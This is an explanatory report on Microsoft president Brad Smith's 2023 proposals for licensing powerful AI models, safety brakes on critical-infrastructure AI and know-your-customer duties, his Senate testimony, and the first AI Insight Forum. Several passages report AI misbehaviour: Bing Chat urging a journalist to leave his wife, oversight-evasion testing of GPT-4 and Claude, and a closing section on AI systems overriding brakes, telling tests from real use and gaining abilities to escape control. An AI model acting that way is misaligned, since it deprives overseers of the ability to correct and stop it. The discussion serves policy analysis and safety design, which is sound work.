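# Brad Smith's 2023 proposals for AI licences and safety brakes, and the first Senate AI Insight Forum

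## What did Brad Smith tell the Senate in September 2023, and where?

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, led the company's 2023 campaign for a law on artificial intelligence (AI). Microsoft wanted governments to license the most powerful AI models, require emergency shut-offs on AI that runs systems such as the power grid, and make AI companies check who their customers are. It set out these proposals in May 2023 in a paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (the Blueprint), and Smith argued for them at a public hearing of a United States Senate subcommittee on 12 September. A full transcript of the hearing exists. The next day Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, brought technology executives, union leaders and civil rights advocates together for the first AI Insight Forum. The forum took place in private, and no transcript of it is known.

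### Microsoft's stake and the Blueprint

The rules Smith was asking for would have applied to several of Microsoft's own businesses, as well as to its smaller competitors. Microsoft ran Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine. It also rented out computing power from its data centres and had invested heavily in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and GPT-4, as The Hill's *Microsoft president backs regulatory agency for AI* noted.

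The Blueprint grew partly out of talks between the White House and the industry. In early May 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and other technology executives met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss the new AI tools. Within days Smith was telling an audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that new laws were necessary, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The paper appeared on 25 May. In it Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*, described the plan as in part a response to the White House's call for safety commitments from AI companies. Its five points were:

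1. Build on the government's existing AI safety work, above all the voluntary risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had completed four months earlier.
2. Require safety brakes, meaning built-in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off, for AI that controls critical infrastructure.
3. Write laws that follow the structure of the technology, with separate duties for those who run applications, models and data centres, and with licences for "highly capable" models.
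4. Promote transparency, and give academic and nonprofit researchers access to AI resources.
5. Form public-private partnerships that use AI against the social problems it brings.

Under the plan's third point, the most capable models would need licences, and under the second, AI that controls critical infrastructure would run only in licensed data centres. Smith thought existing law would be enough for many applications if agencies and courts learned to apply it to AI, but he wanted new law on safety brakes, on the labelling of AI-generated content, and on the most capable models and the data centres that run them. He thought a new government agency would best administer the rules for those models. He made the same case in a speech in Washington on the day of publication, comparing the proposed agency to the regulators of cars and aircraft. Communications Daily's *Microsoft President Smith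 Wants AI Regulator* (2023) reports that he also urged Biden to order the government to buy AI services only from organisations that applied approved safety frameworks.

### Why Congress was considering a law

ChatGPT was less than a year old in September 2023, and businesses were rushing to adopt tools like it. Many members of Congress saw social media as a warning, because they had failed to pass stricter privacy standards for it. Senators also wanted to act before the 2024 presidential election, which they feared faked audio and video would disrupt. In June, Schumer had announced that he was working with members of both parties on "exceedingly ambitious" legislation, but conceded that Congress was in many ways starting from scratch (Jalonick, 2023, *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*). He thought the usual committee hearings were too slow and narrow for the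 subject, and promised a series of forums instead.

Meanwhile the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July. Two senators wanted something with legal force. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and in the week before the hearing they released an outline for an AI statute. Blumenthal summarised this Blumenthal-Hawley framework when he opened the hearing, in the words of the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). It had five main elements:

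- a licensing regime, under which companies engaged in high-risk AI development would need the government's permission;
- an independent oversight body with expertise in AI, to administer and enforce the law alongside other agencies;
- national security measures, including export controls and sanctions;
- transparency about the limits and uses of AI models, with watermarks, disclosure when AI is in use, and data access for researchers;
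- liability for companies whose products breach privacy, violate civil rights or endanger the public.

Blumenthal wanted federal and state officials to enforce these rules, and private citizens to be able to sue. He told colleagues who thought existing law was sufficient that the country has general laws on drug and airline safety and still needs specific ones for medical devices and cars. The senators had circulated the framework for comment, but it was not yet a bill. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

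### The hearing of 12 September

The hearing lasted a little over two hours, and seven senators took part. Three witnesses testified under oath: Smith; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

Smith thanked the two senators for their framework, which he called "a very strong and positive step in the right direction", and then offered three goals. The first was safety and security, for which he wanted licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, and an independent agency to oversee them. The second was to protect citizens and consumers, including their privacy, their civil rights and the needs of children. Here he wanted duties on both the companies that develop AI and those that deploy it, and said that Microsoft was both. He also called for AI to stay under human control, with a safety brake on any system that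 runs critical infrastructure, which he compared to the circuit breaker in a house. The third goal was to remember the technology's promise, and it was the only one for which he suggested an addition to the senators' text. He had in mind AI that would make public services better and cheaper, and he praised the governors of California, North Dakota and Virginia for exploring it.

This was close to a full endorsement, and Smith repeated it in a phone call with GeekWire after the hearing, saying Microsoft was "very supportive" of the framework. Under questioning at the hearing, he qualified his support, telling Blumenthal that licensing was "indispensable" in certain high-risk cases but that no single agency or licence could deal with every harm. He said the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving drugs and learn to assess AI for itself.

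Smith's agreement with Hartzog was more limited than it sounded. Hartzog had warned against "half measures", and Smith closed his opening statement by saying that the professor was right. Hartzog's half measures included audits, assessments and certifications, which he considered necessary but said industry turns into box-ticking. He asked for outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing, and urged lawmakers to consider whether some AI systems should exist at all. Smith's statement proposed no such bans. When Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what avoiding half measures would mean in practice, Smith answered that the terms still needed defining.

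Hawley asked the sharpest questions, which were about children. In his first round he established that Bing Chat was open to users from the age of 13, although Smith could not recall the exact age or explain how Microsoft verified it. In the second round Hawley asked him to commit immediately to a higher age limit and a reliable check. Smith declined, saying that he would not announce a policy without consulting his colleagues and that an AI tutor could help an eighth-grader with algebra. Hawley said that in February the chatbot had urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife, and asked what it would say to a child. Smith replied that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break a system then open to only 20,000 people, and that Microsoft had fixed the fault the next day.

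Smith said this speed of repair set AI apart from social media. Hawley took this as an admission that children would serve as test subjects, and asked why parents should trust the company. "I'm not asking for trust," Smith said, though he hoped to earn it, and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Smith said he meant the one in the senators' framework.

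The reply is a coherent argument for a licensing law, since a regulator's approval would give parents a firmer assurance than a company's word. But it did not answer Hawley's question about what Microsoft would do before any such law passed. It is also unclear whether a licence for advanced models or high-risk uses would have settled the minimum age for a search chatbot. Smith maintained his position afterwards, saying in the GeekWire interview that for a pupil in ninth or tenth grade the benefits of Bing Chat far outweighed the risk of abuse.

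Senators also questioned Smith on several other subjects:

- On faked campaign videos, he preferred relabelling them to taking them down, because removal would make companies into censors.
- On local journalism, he said that news publishers should decide whether AI developers may train on their work, and should be free to bargain collectively.
- On foreign influence campaigns, he recommended "know your customer" rules like those that banks follow.
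- On China, where Hawley wanted Microsoft to close its research centres, he refused, saying that the country supplied 1.5 per cent of the company's revenue and that its data centres there protected the secrets of Western firms.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the panel, was less confident than the sponsors. He thought the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a comprehensive bill and would more likely take small steps.

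### The forum of 13 September

Schumer hosted the forum with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young in the Kennedy Caucus Room, a large room in the Senate's offices. It ran for most of the day. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, that each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice before Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. The guests included Elon Musk of Tesla and X, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Microsoft chief executive Nadella, and Bill Gates, a former Microsoft chief executive. Union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few critics of the industry also attended.

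Schumer counted more than 60 senators in attendance. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, puts the number above 65, about two-thirds of the chamber, and notes that the format did not allow them to ask questions. The previous afternoon, by contrast, Hawley had been able to press Smith on a single product through two rounds of questions. Hawley stayed away from the forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, attended but said that closed sessions for technology companies set a "terrible precedent" for lawmaking. Schumer argued that the format would let experts with different views talk to one another while senators listened.

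The forum is best known for a show of hands. According to the Senate Democrats' transcript *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer said outside the room that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government had a part to play in regulating AI. The question was broad enough that people who disagreed about most of what a law might contain could still agree on it. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, opposed licences in the same discussion, so a raised hand cannot count as support for Smith's proposals. The hosts later described the consensus in milder terms. In their May 2024 roadmap for AI policy, published as the Senate AI Working Group, they wrote that all attendees saw an important role for government "in fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails".

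### Was Smith in the room?

The same roadmap is the best evidence that Smith took part. Its appendix lists 31 participants in the inaugural forum, and the fifth is "Brad Smith – President, Microsoft". Nadella and Gates are listed separately. Two statements from the time also suggest that he attended. At the hearing, Blumenthal singled out Smith for thanks as someone "who has to be here tomorrow to talk to my colleagues privately". On the day of the forum, the episode page for Politico's podcast interview *What Microsoft’s Brad Smith wants from Schumer on AI* introduced him as one of the technology leaders joining it.

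Accounts of the forum usually mention Nadella and Gates but not Smith, probably because there were two kinds of guest. Miller says Schumer brought together 22 people, nine fewer than the roadmap lists. Nine organisations on the longer list have two names each. Meta, for example, sent Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, as well as Zuckerberg, and Google sent its own head of global affairs, Kent Walker, as well as Pichai. If each organisation had one principal guest, and Gates counts separately as a former executive, exactly 22 remain. Smith would then have come as Nadella's companion, but this is an inference from the lists, and no source states it.

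If only the principal guests had three minutes each, Smith may not have spoken in that part of the day. Axios (2023) reported that an afternoon session would go further into regulatory questions such as licensing, which he had testified about the day before, but the roadmap does not show which sessions he attended. Jalonick and O'Brien report what Musk, Zuckerberg, Gates, Krishna and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised in the discussion, but attribute nothing to Smith or Nadella. There is good evidence that Smith attended, but what he contributed to the discussion, if anything, is unknown.

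## How would licences for the most powerful AI models have worked?

Smith wanted licences for only a small part of the AI industry. In the Blueprint, he divided the technology into three layers (applications, models and data centres) and argued that only the last two needed new laws.

GPT-4 belongs to the middle layer. OpenAI developed it in San Francisco, using a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for the company in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa. The supercomputer had more than 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the calculation in training. The data centre is the bottom layer. Applications such as ChatGPT and Bing Chat, which pass a user's request to the model and display its answer, make up the top layer.

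### Why only two layers needed new law

AI affects people's safety and rights most directly through applications, and Smith thought existing law already covered much of the harm there. A bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it approves mortgages, even if software makes the decision. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his written testimony for the September hearing, Smith (2023) wrote, "We don't need new laws to make this happen." To apply existing law, though, an agency such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would need experts who could judge how aircraft makers use AI. Smith also thought most models needed no new rules, because they do one narrow job, such as translating text or recognising patterns in images.

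The exception was the "highly capable" model, which can do many jobs and whose makers cannot fully predict its behaviour. Microsoft had seen abilities emerge in large models that nobody could observe in smaller ones, and had sometimes learned a model's limits only through controlled releases to users. Smith said American developers had high standards, but he did not want the public to depend on developers' self-restraint, since others might be careless or hostile. He included data centres because developers need them to build and run these models, so they would be a practical place for a regulator to enforce the rules.

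At the hearing, Smith went beyond this scheme by also asking for licences for high-risk uses. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he compares the requirement to a driving licence. His request was closer to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework than to the Blueprint, where he had singled out only the control of critical infrastructure as a use that should need a licence.

### Which models would need a licence

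Smith proposed to begin with a compute threshold, a limit on the computing power used in training. Compute is convenient for regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts. The Blueprint gives no figure for the limit, and Smith called compute an imperfect measure that was unlikely to last. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and a new model design could break the link between compute and capability altogether.

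The problem could become serious within a few years. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay, cites image recognition, where the cost of training a model to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. If the whole saving came from better algorithms, a developer in 2019 could have matched a model trained exactly at a 2012 threshold with just over 2 per cent of the permitted computation.

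Smith therefore wanted to replace the compute threshold "in short order" with one based on capability. A model would need a licence if it was highly capable in areas that matter for safety and security, or if it made a breakthrough that people needed to understand before going further. He conceded that this was much more complex. Regulators would need agreed tests, and Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the AI developer Stability AI, doubted that regulators were ready. He told Axios (*Battle brewing over AI licensing*, 2023) that they first had to know what they were measuring, which could include the quality of a model's data, its tendency to bias and its access to the internet.

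A capability threshold also cannot determine who must notify a regulator before training begins, because developers can measure a model's abilities only after at least partly training it. The law would probably still have needed some measure of compute for that purpose.

### From the training run to release

The Blueprint and the written testimony describe much the same conditions for a licence. In order, they are:

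1. **Notice.** The developer tells the regulator in advance about a large training run.
2. **Risk assessment.** The developer looks for dangerous capabilities and for unexpected breakthroughs.
3. **Testing.** Experts inside and outside the company test the model extensively before release, with several checkpoints along the way. Outside testing of this kind already existed in 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a research group, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and concluded that neither was yet capable of it.
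4. **Controlled release.** The terms of release depend on the risk that remains and on how well users and regulators could manage it.
5. **Monitoring.** After release, the developer checks that the safeguards work and that people can still control the model.

A new agency would run the system and exchange information with licence holders throughout. Smith also wanted governments with similar aims to recognise one another's decisions, so that a model judged safe in one country would qualify in another. He cited as a precedent the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose common standards allow an aircraft to fly from Brussels to New York without a refit.

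All five conditions are procedures. Smith did not say what test result should lead a regulator to refuse a licence, and he offered Microsoft's help in defining the threshold and the requirements. Governments needed that expertise because the leading developers knew these models best, but accepting such help would also have given the companies seeking licences a part in setting the standard they would have to meet.

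### A licence to develop, or only to deploy?

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked whether a company would need a licence to train a model, to sell access to it, or to buy and use it. "Mostly I would say it should be a license to deploy," Smith replied. Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a licence to use a GPT model in Office, or whether the model would need one before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter.

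Smith compared licensing to aircraft certification. The FAA certifies that a new Boeing plane is safe before Boeing can sell it to United Airlines, and a regulator would likewise certify a future model, which Smith called "GPT-12", before its release. During training, the developer might only have to tell an independent authority when a run began and ended, so that officials could follow its progress as they might follow an airliner's construction. To keep the government from slowing everything down, he wanted industry standards for training, national regulation and some international coordination.

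The Blueprint, by contrast, refers to a licence "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model. Power over development would let a regulator stop a training run, rather than having to wait until the model was finished, when someone might already have stolen it. Smith warned in the Blueprint that moving a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from one country to another was "currently trivial".

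There are also reasons to prefer the answer Smith gave Ossoff. A permit to train a model would have to depend on forecasts of its abilities, which Microsoft itself found hard to predict. Dally, the Nvidia scientist, added that developers who could not create a model in the United States would create it somewhere else. Smith may not have changed his mind since May. The Blueprint was inconsistent, and his testimony matched its chart, which proposed safety requirements before a model's release, followed by a licence for deployment, and placed the licence covering training at the data-centre layer.

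The aircraft comparison shows who would hold the licence and when more clearly than it shows what a regulator would test. An airliner has one main job, whereas Smith supposed for the sake of argument that GPT-4 could do 10,000 things well. Certification can also fail. Blumenthal cited the redesign of the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where other countries looked to American regulators for approval, but the FAA had certified the original design before two of the aircraft crashed.

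### The small model with one dangerous skill

Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith thought models like GPT-4 were relatively easy to regulate because they were expensive and there might be only one, two or ten of them. He then described a harder case in which an academic at Hartzog's university builds an open-source model, which anyone may download and modify. The model does only four things well and needs few chips and little data, but someone could use it to create the next virus to spread around the world.

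A compute threshold would miss this model because training it takes so little computation. A capability threshold would cover it, but only if somebody tested it, and the regulator would not know in advance which of many small models to test. Lowering the compute threshold enough to catch it would also cover many harmless academic projects. Smith called this a "conundrum" and said the law should not require licences from people who did not need them.

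Dally proposed regulating AI by application instead, with strict rules for a model that chooses a medical procedure and light rules for one that controls a building's temperature. That works when a hospital or landlord uses a model openly, but someone using a model to make a virus would not apply for approval.

Microsoft's partial answer was to build safety controls into its data centres, so that open-source models could run there without causing such harm. The controls would not affect copies running elsewhere, and Dally pointed out that the parameters of most models, even very large ones, would fit on a big USB drive. When Ossoff asked how anyone could detect a small model on an offline device, Hartzog said there were limits to what the authorities would ever know. He feared that trying to track the whole chain of AI development would require unprecedented surveillance and still fail.

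### Would licences protect the companies that asked for them?

Many critics thought the proposal would entrench the leading developers. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023), a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued more generally that strict model licensing would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and would concentrate power.

From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalled that broadcasting licences were once meant to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop those duties, while licence holders kept their protection from competitors. He expected AI licences to enrich established firms in the same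 way. The parallel is imperfect, because two stations cannot share a frequency but a regulator could license any number of models, though his account of how licence holders gain political influence still applies to AI.

Microsoft also stood to gain as a supplier of computing power. The Blueprint would have required developers of the most capable models to use licensed data centres, which Microsoft was well placed to run. Smith anticipated the objection, writing that developers would have a choice of suppliers and could also qualify to run their own data centres. This would prevent a monopoly, but few companies could afford such a facility, and most of those were already large.

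Supporters also replied that the rules would leave smaller firms alone. The Blueprint exempted most models, and Smith told Ossoff that licences should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have them. Hawley told Axios that he had in mind something closer to disclosure with some guardrails, because a very onerous system would defeat its purpose. Blumenthal said that firms with fewer resources could be helped to comply, but did not explain how. A high threshold would spare most start-ups, but a new company would still need a licence once it began to compete with the leading developers. Making the licence affordable for that company would mean requiring less evidence of safety.

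### Enforcement and open models

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that malicious developers can ignore a licence requirement. Governments could watch data centres for large training runs, but as training became cheaper they would have to watch more and more of them. The essay gives the example of Falcon, one of the most capable open models of the time, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. At $1.44 an hour for each chip, the lowest rental price the essay quotes, that comes to about $800,000. On this view, licensing could delay the spread of any given capability by a few years at most.

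A defender of licences might accept that estimate and still want the delay, because it would give governments time to prepare. To focus on the newest models, regulators could also raise the threshold as the technology advanced. But they would then stop covering older capabilities just as these became cheap, which would be bad if any were dangerous.

Developers of open models would also have struggled to meet the licence conditions. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot limit who uses the model afterwards or reliably monitor what they do with it, so the rules on controlled release and monitoring might have effectively banned open frontier models. Brooks said that Stability AI could be transparent about a model's performance and risks but could not know how the wider community would use it. He was wary of a line that let "a handful of firms" continue advanced research and shut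 out everyone else. Smith's written testimony listed the effect on open-source models among the questions for Congress to consider but did not propose a solution.

Wheeler thought that open models would defeat the licensing system anyway. He compared them to pirate radio stations, such as one the FCC had traced to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He wanted to keep the plan's safety standards and new agency, and apply them to every AI provider without requiring licences. The agency would judge products by their effects, as the FCC does when it checks that a talking toy does not interfere with radio signals.

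This would be a sensible way to deal with fraud or discrimination, where a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim. It would work less well for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because a penalty would come too late. Approval before release makes most sense for such harms. Yet, judging by Smith's own example, a small model could cause one without reaching the threshold for a licence.

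### Hartzog's half measures

Hartzog thought lawmakers should require more of companies than Smith proposed. He objected to half measures such as audits mainly because they leave the industry's business model and financial incentives unchanged. The same objection applies to risk assessments and testing if a company can complete them and then release its product as planned.

Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, nevertheless favoured licences as one way to make companies prove themselves worthy of trust before they enter a market. A company would have to justify releasing a system, rather than society having to show that it was dangerous. He wanted to combine licences with strong liability and with legal duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality towards the people AI systems affect. A duty of loyalty, for example, would forbid a company from using AI for its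 own benefit at the expense of the people who rely on it.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected to the same shift in the burden of proof. In *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’*, it complained that regulators were treating new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent" and wanted to put them through a costly certification process. The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to delay a useful product or to release a harmful one. Hartzog's position is more persuasive for Smith's narrow class of frontier models, whose makers admitted that they could not fully predict their behaviour. It is weaker for ordinary software, which Smith did not propose to license.

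### Where the other companies stood

OpenAI was Microsoft's main ally. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI disagree on government oversight of AI* reports that he and his co-authors went further a week later in a blog post about "superintelligence". They called for an international authority, similar to the one for atomic energy, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

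IBM opposed licences. Montgomery (2023), who testified for the company at the hearing where Altman spoke, recommended "precision regulation", with rules that depend on the risk of each use, such as credit applications or criminal investigations. In July IBM told the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" and that every agency should become an AI agency. In an opinion piece in IT-Online, the company also warned of "a serious blow to open innovation" and a form of regulatory capture.

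Google objected to the proposed regulator. In a June filing, it rejected a "Department of AI" and preferred to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology advise the agencies that already supervised banks, hospitals and other industries, according to Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). Microsoft had a similar view on regulating AI applications, and the Blueprint quotes Google's advice on the subject with approval. But the two companies disagreed about whether frontier models needed their own agency.

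Meta had taken no position on licensing by July, when it was preparing to release its open model LLaMA for commercial use. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called LLaMA the "canary in the coal mine" for the effect of licences on open models. Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, doubted that the industry's enthusiasm for regulation would last. He expected companies to find fault with specific bills once Congress introduced them, as they had with bills on social media.

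## What would safety brakes and know-your-customer duties have required?

Safety brakes would have required companies whose AI controlled critical infrastructure to be able to stop it. Know-your-customer duties would have required companies that sold access to powerful AI to know who was buying. Both of these proposals by Smith dealt with AI already in use, whereas a licence would have applied mainly before a model's release.

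### The elevator and its brake

In the Blueprint, Smith told the story of Elisha Otis, whom he credits with inventing the elevator. In the 1850s, Otis found that the public thought his machines were too dangerous to ride. At the 1854 World's Fair in New York, he cut the cable holding an elevator above the crowd, and a new safety brake caught the car at once. In his written testimony, Smith added that city building codes soon required such brakes. In his spoken statement, he used the circuit breaker as his example instead of the elevator.

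In the story, the brake also made people willing to use a machine they had feared, so a law requiring brakes could help the industry it regulated. Smith's other examples gave human operators a larger role. School buses need emergency brakes and drivers who know how to use them, and an aircraft's collision warnings leave the decision to the pilot.

Elevator brakes are a fairly easy case, however, because they respond to one kind of failure and a stopped elevator is usually safe. An AI system can fail in ways nobody anticipated, and switching it off may do harm if a city depends on it.

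### Which systems would need a brake

The American government already recognised 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including energy, communications and the emergency services. Smith did not want a brake on every AI tool in those sectors. He suggested starting with systems that met four criteria:

- they take decisions or actions that affect large networks;
- they handle physical inputs or outputs;
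- they operate at least semi-autonomously;
- they could cause physical, economic or environmental harm on a large scale.

A system would have to meet all four. Suppose an electricity company runs two AI systems. The first balances the grid by reading sensors, forecasting demand and adjusting the output of power stations, without waiting for anyone's approval. The second answers customers' questions about their bills.

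| Criterion | Grid-balancing AI | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Affects a large network | Yes, it instructs power stations across a region | No, each answer concerns one account |
| Handles physical inputs or outputs | Yes, it reads sensors and changes the flow of power | No, it handles text |
| Is at least semi-autonomous | Yes | Yes, it replies without a person's approval |
| Could cause large-scale harm | Yes, a blackout | Unlikely, a wrong answer about a bill |
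| Needs a safety brake | Yes | No |

Smith gave customer-service agents as an example of low-risk AI. But the two systems could run on the same model, so a regulator would have to look at what each one was connected to. If the company later allowed the assistant to turn down thousands of customers' heating during peak demand, it could meet all four criteria without any change to the model.

The second criterion would not have required a brake on an AI that ran a national payment system, because such an AI handles nothing physical, even though it could do enormous economic damage. Smith offered the list only as a starting point, and a regulator could have widened it.

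### From design to daily operation

The Blueprint and Smith's written testimony set out four steps:

1. The government defines the class of high-risk systems that need brakes.
2. Developers build the brake into the design, along with a means of avoiding unintended consequences in the first place.
3. The companies that deploy these systems test and monitor them regularly, and prove that they can operate the brake and that people remain in control.
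4. The systems run only in licensed AI data centres, which have a second brake of their own.

Smith acknowledged that few AI systems had such control over infrastructure in 2023, but he wanted rules in place before such systems became common. He expected the brake to vary between systems and left most of the engineering open, including how quickly a brake should act and what should take over afterwards. What takes over matters most for the grid-balancing AI, because supply has to match demand continuously. The company could not simply stop the system as Otis stopped his elevator. It would need conventional software or human controllers ready to take over within seconds, and it would have to test that handover as well as the off switch.

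In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Dally, the Nvidia scientist, tells Blumenthal that an AI's output cannot cause harm unless someone connects it to something harmful, and that a human should stand between the two wherever grievous harm is possible. This differs from a safety brake, which lets the AI act alone and relies on somebody noticing when it goes wrong. Human review would work well for a medical decision, which a doctor has time to consider. It would work less well for a power grid that needs constant small adjustments, because the person reviewing them would either slow the system down or approve its instructions without reading them.

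### The data centre's licence and its second brake

Under Smith's proposal, licensed AI data centres would also host the most capable models. He compared this licensing to the regulation of telecommunications networks. To get a licence, a data centre would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and perhaps show that it complied with export controls. Electricity companies and model developers could apply for licences for their own facilities.

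A licensed data centre would also have continuing duties to protect models from attack, share threat intelligence with their developers and the regulator, and help enforce export controls. It would have to be able to intervene if the brake in the application failed.

A second brake is useful because the fault that disables the first may not affect it. But the data centre's staff would know much less about electricity than the company, and during a storm they might be unable to tell a dangerous instruction from an unusual but correct one. They might not see the instruction at all. Some cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, offer "confidential" computing that hides customers' data even from the provider, as Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The provider could still cut the system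 off, but somebody else would have to notice the fault first. Smith expected the company, the data centre and the regulator to coordinate closely, but did not say which of them would give the order to stop.

### Know your cloud, your customer and your content

Banks must verify their customers' identities, judge how risky each customer is and watch transactions for suspicious activity. Smith wanted to adapt this "know your customer" (KYC) principle to AI and add two further duties, under the name KY3C.

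The duty to know the cloud would require developers of highly capable models to use a licensed data centre. This would reduce the risk of an attacker exploiting a data centre's weak security to corrupt a model. Developers could comply largely by checking that the data centre had a licence.

The know-your-customer duty was less settled. In the Blueprint, Smith assigned it to whichever company dealt directly with the customer, whether that was the model's developer, the application's provider or the cloud operator. In his testimony, he started with the cloud operator and said developers and providers of very sensitive applications might also need to know their customers. Both versions focused on sensitive or high-risk uses. The data centre in the illustration would therefore verify the electricity company, but the company would probably not have to check the identity of everyone who asked its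 assistant about a bill. Smith said more thought was needed on who should collect and keep customers' data.

Data centres might also have had to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate. This would have helped enforce the licensing of models, because a developer that trained one without permission would have risked being reported by the data centre it used.

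The content duty, owed to the public, would have required companies that deployed AI to label images, audio and video that it had produced or altered, at least where there was a significant risk of harm. They could use watermarks or provenance technology, which attaches a signed record of a file's origin. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and others had founded a coalition to set a common standard for such records, and Microsoft promised to apply it to pictures from its Designer and Bing Image Creator products.

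At the hearing Kennedy asked whether people had a right to know that a "robot" had made what they were seeing, and who owned it. Smith agreed in general, but made an exception for writing. He said that a senator who reads out a speech does not announce which paragraph an aide drafted, and that someone who uses AI for a first draft may likewise make the text their own. He also hesitated over naming the owner in every case, because anonymous political speech has a long history in the United States.

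Labels work best with honest users, since anyone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that does not add them. Dally also suggested having cameras and recorders sign genuine material when they capture it. Hartzog considered disclosure necessary but worried that it would be another half measure on its own. Disclosure would not change the advertising business that rewards platforms for spreading lies.

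### What banks' experience suggests

Egan, of the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out the customer duty in more detail a month after the hearing. American cloud providers then did not have to verify who was renting advanced AI computing. Under their scheme, a provider would identify the company renting the computing, its directors, and anyone who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing was for, and watch for changes in use.

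The provider would then report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Reasons for a report could include being on a US sanctions list, having an unclear source of funding, or requesting far more computing power than the leading models needed. Egan and Heim suggested that these requirements start at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which would cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had used that much by 2023, so most customers would have noticed no difference.

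Smith told Ossoff that KYC rules had worked in banking for 30 years and, though not perfect, had done a lot of good against terrorist and criminal uses of money. The history that Egan and Heim recount suggests some conditions for that success. Regulators did not enforce American reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston produced a sharp rise in reports. Customers also evaded the rules. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. Others hid behind shell companies.

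An AI developer could try to avoid know-your-customer checks by dividing a project among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim wanted providers to look for linked accounts and share information, which would require guidance on competition law. Because the scheme would cover so few customers, compliance should cost much less than in banking, where American institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on it in 2022.

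However, a cloud provider may find it harder than a bank does to recognise suspicious activity. Training a new model and running an existing one for many users both take a lot of computing power, and a provider cannot easily verify a customer's stated purpose. Egan and Heim thought that the number of chips, how they were connected and the hours of use would give useful clues.

### Could an AI work around its brakes?

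Smith raised this objection himself in the Blueprint, asking whether AI systems that became more capable than people could predict how humans would respond and override the brakes. He answered by citing the Alignment Research Center's reassuring results for GPT-4 and Claude.

The objection was about future systems, and the tests covered only two models from early 2023. Smith accepted that testing would have to continue, and used this to argue for regulating frontier models. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has weakened his answer. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and are improving in some of the abilities they would need to escape control.

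This affects the design of a brake as well as the case for having one. A brake that depended on the AI to report its own faults would offer little protection against a system that concealed them. Separate equipment that blocked any instruction outside fixed limits would be more robust, since it would work whatever the AI's reason for giving the instruction. Smith's call for brakes at several levels allows for such equipment but does not require it. By October 2026 he was asking for an emergency brake for AI developers too, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*.

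### Portable models and the missing chokepoint

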